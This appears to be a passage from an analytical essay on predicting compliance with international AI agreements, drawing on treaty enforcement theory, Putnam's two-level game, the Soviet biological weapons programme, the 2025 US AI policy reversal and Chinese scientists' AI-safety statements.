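With δ at 0.95, two periods of punishment will deter a government that gains up to about 1.85b by cheating, and endless punishment will deter one that gains up to 19b. In an example where two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, Downs and colleagues calculate that two periods of punishment can support a 5 per cent cut. Even endless punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper.

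Their evidence includes the SALT II treaty of 1979, which limited missile launchers and bombers but let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its members cheated. It allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American ones weighed nearly 36,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent heavier than Japan had announced. Ambiguity and incapacity are poor explanations for the cheating, because shipbuilders know what their ships weigh.

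Some deep agreements have survived with little enforcement, including the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Downs and colleagues reply that such cases may look deeper than they were, because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. This argument is less convincing for a treaty signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Depth is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty.

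On the enforcement view, governments will readily sign an agreement to publish AI safety reports and will mostly keep it, especially if their labs already publish such reports. Their compliance would be little evidence that they would keep an agreement to stop training the most capable models, because a country that cheated on that agreement might gain a lead worth far more than any penalty. On this view, officials' sincerity matters less than who would detect the cheating and what they would do about it.

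### Negotiating at home and abroad

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments and also with people at home, such as legislators, ministries and interest groups, whose approval the agreement needs. Putnam suggests treating "state" as a plural noun, because a country's policymakers often disagree about what it should do.

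His main example is the 1978 Bonn economic summit. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan to pursue faster growth, and the United States to stop holding down domestic oil prices. In each country, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but couldn't get it adopted without that foreign pressure. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended in public to be reluctant but privately favoured the stimulus. A forecaster who believed Schmidt's speeches, or who counted supporters inside each government before the summit, would have expected no deal.

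Putnam uses the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that people at home would accept. Suppose American senators would accept a treaty with China only if it allowed at least six inspections of Chinese data centres a year, while Chinese security officials would accept at most ten. The two governments can agree on any number from six to ten. If the Chinese officials lower their limit to four, no agreement is possible, even if both presidents want one and their negotiators trust each other.

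People without a formal vote can also block an agreement. Japan's military had a special role in approving the 1930 London Naval Treaty, and Putnam treats trade unions' refusal to cooperate with an austerity plan as a rejection of it. AI labs might have similar power if a government needed their engineers to make inspections work.

Putnam also distinguishes cheating from involuntary defection, in which a leader makes a sincere promise but can't get it accepted at home. An American president who signs an AI treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve it, so 34 senators can block it if all 100 vote. A forecaster trying to predict this kind of failure needs to know the senators' views, and knowing whether the president is sincere helps very little.

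### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, in April 1972. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a huge expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971. The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some of the plants could together have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving the order.

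The managerial account fails badly here. The Soviet Union had enough capacity to build its biological weapons programme, and the convention clearly banned producing such weapons. Chayes and Chayes wrote in 1993 that the violations the United States alleged against the Soviet Union each year were all open to dispute except one, a radar station in Siberia. Those allegations had included biological weapons, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted to an offensive programme in 1992.

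The enforcement account explains the case better. American and Soviet negotiators had removed the inspections proposed in Britain's draft treaty, so cheating was hard to detect. In October 1989 the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Even then, the American and British governments complained only privately, partly to avoid weakening the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

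But the United States gave up its weapons despite the same lack of inspections. President Nixon had decided to do so in 1969, before the convention existed. The convention therefore required much more change from the Soviet Union, which had not stopped its program, than from the United States, which had. A forecaster could not have learned of this difference from the convention's text.

#### What the diplomats knew

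In 1990 Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet biological weapons programme, brought the Soviet Foreign Ministry a reply to the American and British complaint about the programme. According to slides published by CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

That January the ministry had tried to be slightly more open. Its officials proposed telling Western governments about an ongoing investigation into a 1979 anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and exchanging some information with the Americans. Documents in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected on 10 January. Karpov withdrew the wording the next day. In August the foreign minister, Eduard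 Shevardnadze, told the American secretary of state that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. In his memoirs, Shevardnadze alluded to the episode and wrote that lying was always unproductive.

A forecaster who knew that some Soviet diplomats wanted more openness could still have been wrong to expect it. The diplomats had little control over the weapons, and the people who controlled the weapons could overrule the diplomats within a day.

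#### What the scientists wanted

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a talented biochemist, had helped persuade the Soviet leadership to begin the expansion. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that Soviet genetics had fallen far behind after Stalin and Khrushchev backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Ovchinnikov wanted it to catch up, and reportedly said that the leadership would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but several former weapons scientists said Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological warfare and used it to gain money and power.

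To predict a weapons programme, someone would have needed to know who paid for Soviet science as well as that Ovchinnikov cared mostly about molecular biology. His interest in biology alone might have led them to predict a peaceful research programme. Ovchinnikov had an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological weapons programme, and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, left most military decisions to the Defence Ministry. The interests of one well-placed scientist mattered a great deal, but they led to weapons only because of how research was funded.

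Asking ordinary scientists would not have helped much. Managers gave some of them a cover story about civilian work and told others that the research was defensive. At Vector, a large virus institute, only 30 of the 4,200 staff had clearance to know that the work was for offensive weapons. If an investigator had picked 100 employees at random, there would have been about a 49 per cent chance that none of them had this clearance:

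(1 − 30/4,200)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.49.

Staff without clearance may still have guessed what the work was for. Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist in the programme, said that anyone but a child would have understood. But KGB officers told scientists that the Americans were doing the same thing, so even people who disliked biological weapons could believe they were defending their country.

#### What the leaders did

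Gorbachev's views would also have misled a forecaster. He promoted openness and agreed to deep cuts in nuclear and conventional weapons over his military's objections. Another set of documents from Hoffman (2010) shows that in the same years the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov helped American scientists get past Soviet military secrecy. Yet when British prime minister Margaret Thatcher asked Gorbachev about biological weapons in June 1990, he said that Soviet facilities were working in the field but "not quite in this direction", according to slides published by LLNL (2011), an American weapons laboratory.

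Leitenberg is certain from Politburo documents that Gorbachev knew the Soviet biological weapons programme was illegal. But Soviet officers also lied to him about it, and by 1990 he was losing power and depended more on hardliners. Yeltsin promised to end the programme and dismiss the officers who ran it. He issued a decree in April 1992, but the officers kept their jobs, and Russian negotiators later blocked inspections of the military laboratories. Jones and Olken's study of leaders' deaths suggests that leaders matter most where nobody can block them, and the military could block Yeltsin by failing to obey him.

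The best clues were physical, such as factories far larger than a vaccine programme would need. Most of what historians know comes from civilian scientists, because the military's files remain closed. Military officials may have had arguments about the programme that would change historians' account of it.

### The American reversal of 2025

The American government's change in AI safety policy is a better test of whether leaders or career staff matter more to a government's conduct, because it began on a known date. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. His administration then set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the federal standards agency. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

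In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. The director of the US AI Safety Institute left that month. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

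US AI policy changed when Trump replaced Biden, although the civil servants who worked on AI had not all changed their minds. A survey of them in December 2024 would have been nearly useless for predicting the new policy. The Republican Party's 2024 platform would have predicted it much better, because it promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

This is strong evidence that political leaders can determine a government's public position. It is harder to explain under the strict incentives view, because the United States was competing with China under both presidents. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump took office, and the model's success made many Americans think their lead was smaller than they had believed. A president from either party might have worried more about speed after that.

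The institute kept much of its technical role after it was renamed, but with more emphasis on national security and foreign competitors. Its new instructions still included voluntary testing agreements with labs and checks for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 gave it more work of this kind. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which found them less capable and less secure than American ones.

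Career staff may have preserved the testing by describing it in terms their new superiors liked. Or the new leaders may have wanted such tests all along, since even someone who dislikes regulation can worry about terrorists and Chinese software. The published record fits both explanations. Either way, a forecaster who inferred from Trump's hostility to "AI safety" that the government would stop testing models would have been wrong.

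Trump kept to his public position. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in September 2026 he rejected the lab leaders' call for a slowdown. But his administration did not always leave AI companies alone, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. As of December 2026, Trump's statements were a reasonable guide to whether he would endorse a slowdown, but a poor guide to how his officials would treat a particular company or test. They were also less useful for predicting an agreement that must last beyond January 2029, when his term ends.

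### Reading Chinese scientists

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have warned about AI in terms similar to those used at Anthropic. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, have signed several statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. Forecasters sometimes infer from such statements that the Chinese government would accept strict international limits. The table compares some of the scientists' proposals with the nearest official measures.

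| What the scientists proposed | Nearest official measure | Force of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of models above a certain level of capability (2023) | Rules of 2023 requiring many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register | Binding, but much of the testing concerns forbidden content |
| No AI that copies or improves itself without human approval (March 2024) | A safety framework of September 2024 that lists loss of human control as a risk | Guidance |
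| International plans for AI emergencies (September 2024) | Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 for early warning and emergency response systems | A leader's instruction, without published limits on models |

The warnings may be signals of official views, partly because some of the people who gave them have standing with the government. Xue Lan, a policy scholar who signed some of the statements, has led a government committee of experts on AI governance, and Xi wrote Yao a public letter of praise in 2024. The Chinese authorities also restrict political speech, so prominent people probably could not keep repeating these warnings if senior officials strongly objected. Official language has moved in the same direction. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety, and changes to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mention monitoring AI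 risks.

The timing doesn't prove that the scientists influenced anyone. Officials read the same research and saw the same models, and they might have added these risks to their documents anyway. The government also has reasons to tolerate the warnings even if it doesn't intend to slow down, because the warnings make China look responsible and might encourage American restraint.

A forecaster can allow for this with a simple calculation. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that China's leaders would accept strict limits. She guesses that they would let scientists speak this way 90 per cent of the time if they would accept limits and 60 per cent of the time if they wouldn't. The odds then rise from 40:60 to

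(40 × 0.9):(60 × 0.6) = 36:36,

so her estimate should rise from 40 to 50 per cent. The warnings are some evidence, but much less than they would be if only a government that wanted limits would permit them.

China's strongest measures also suggest different priorities. Its binding rules on chatbots deal largely with what the public can read, and in August 2025 the government adopted a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. The plan makes it harder to believe that officials would accept a broad slowdown, though they may see no conflict between rapid adoption and safety. As the Soviet case shows, scientists who speak to foreigners may know nothing about a military programme or have no influence over it.

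The comparison with the Soviet Union is also limited, because the Soviet government officially denied having a programme, whereas Chinese officials openly say they want to lead in AI. Chinese scientists are also arguing in public for particular rules, which is more informative than a diplomat's denial.

Putnam's account suggests a more modest conclusion from their statements, that some well-connected people in China would support an agreement, as some did in each government before the Bonn summit. These people might win the argument if the United States offered to accept the same limits, even if they would otherwise lose it. It would be stronger evidence of the leadership's intentions if Chinese regulators delayed a leading Chinese model because of its dangerous abilities, or if the security ministries agreed to let foreigners inspect a data centre.
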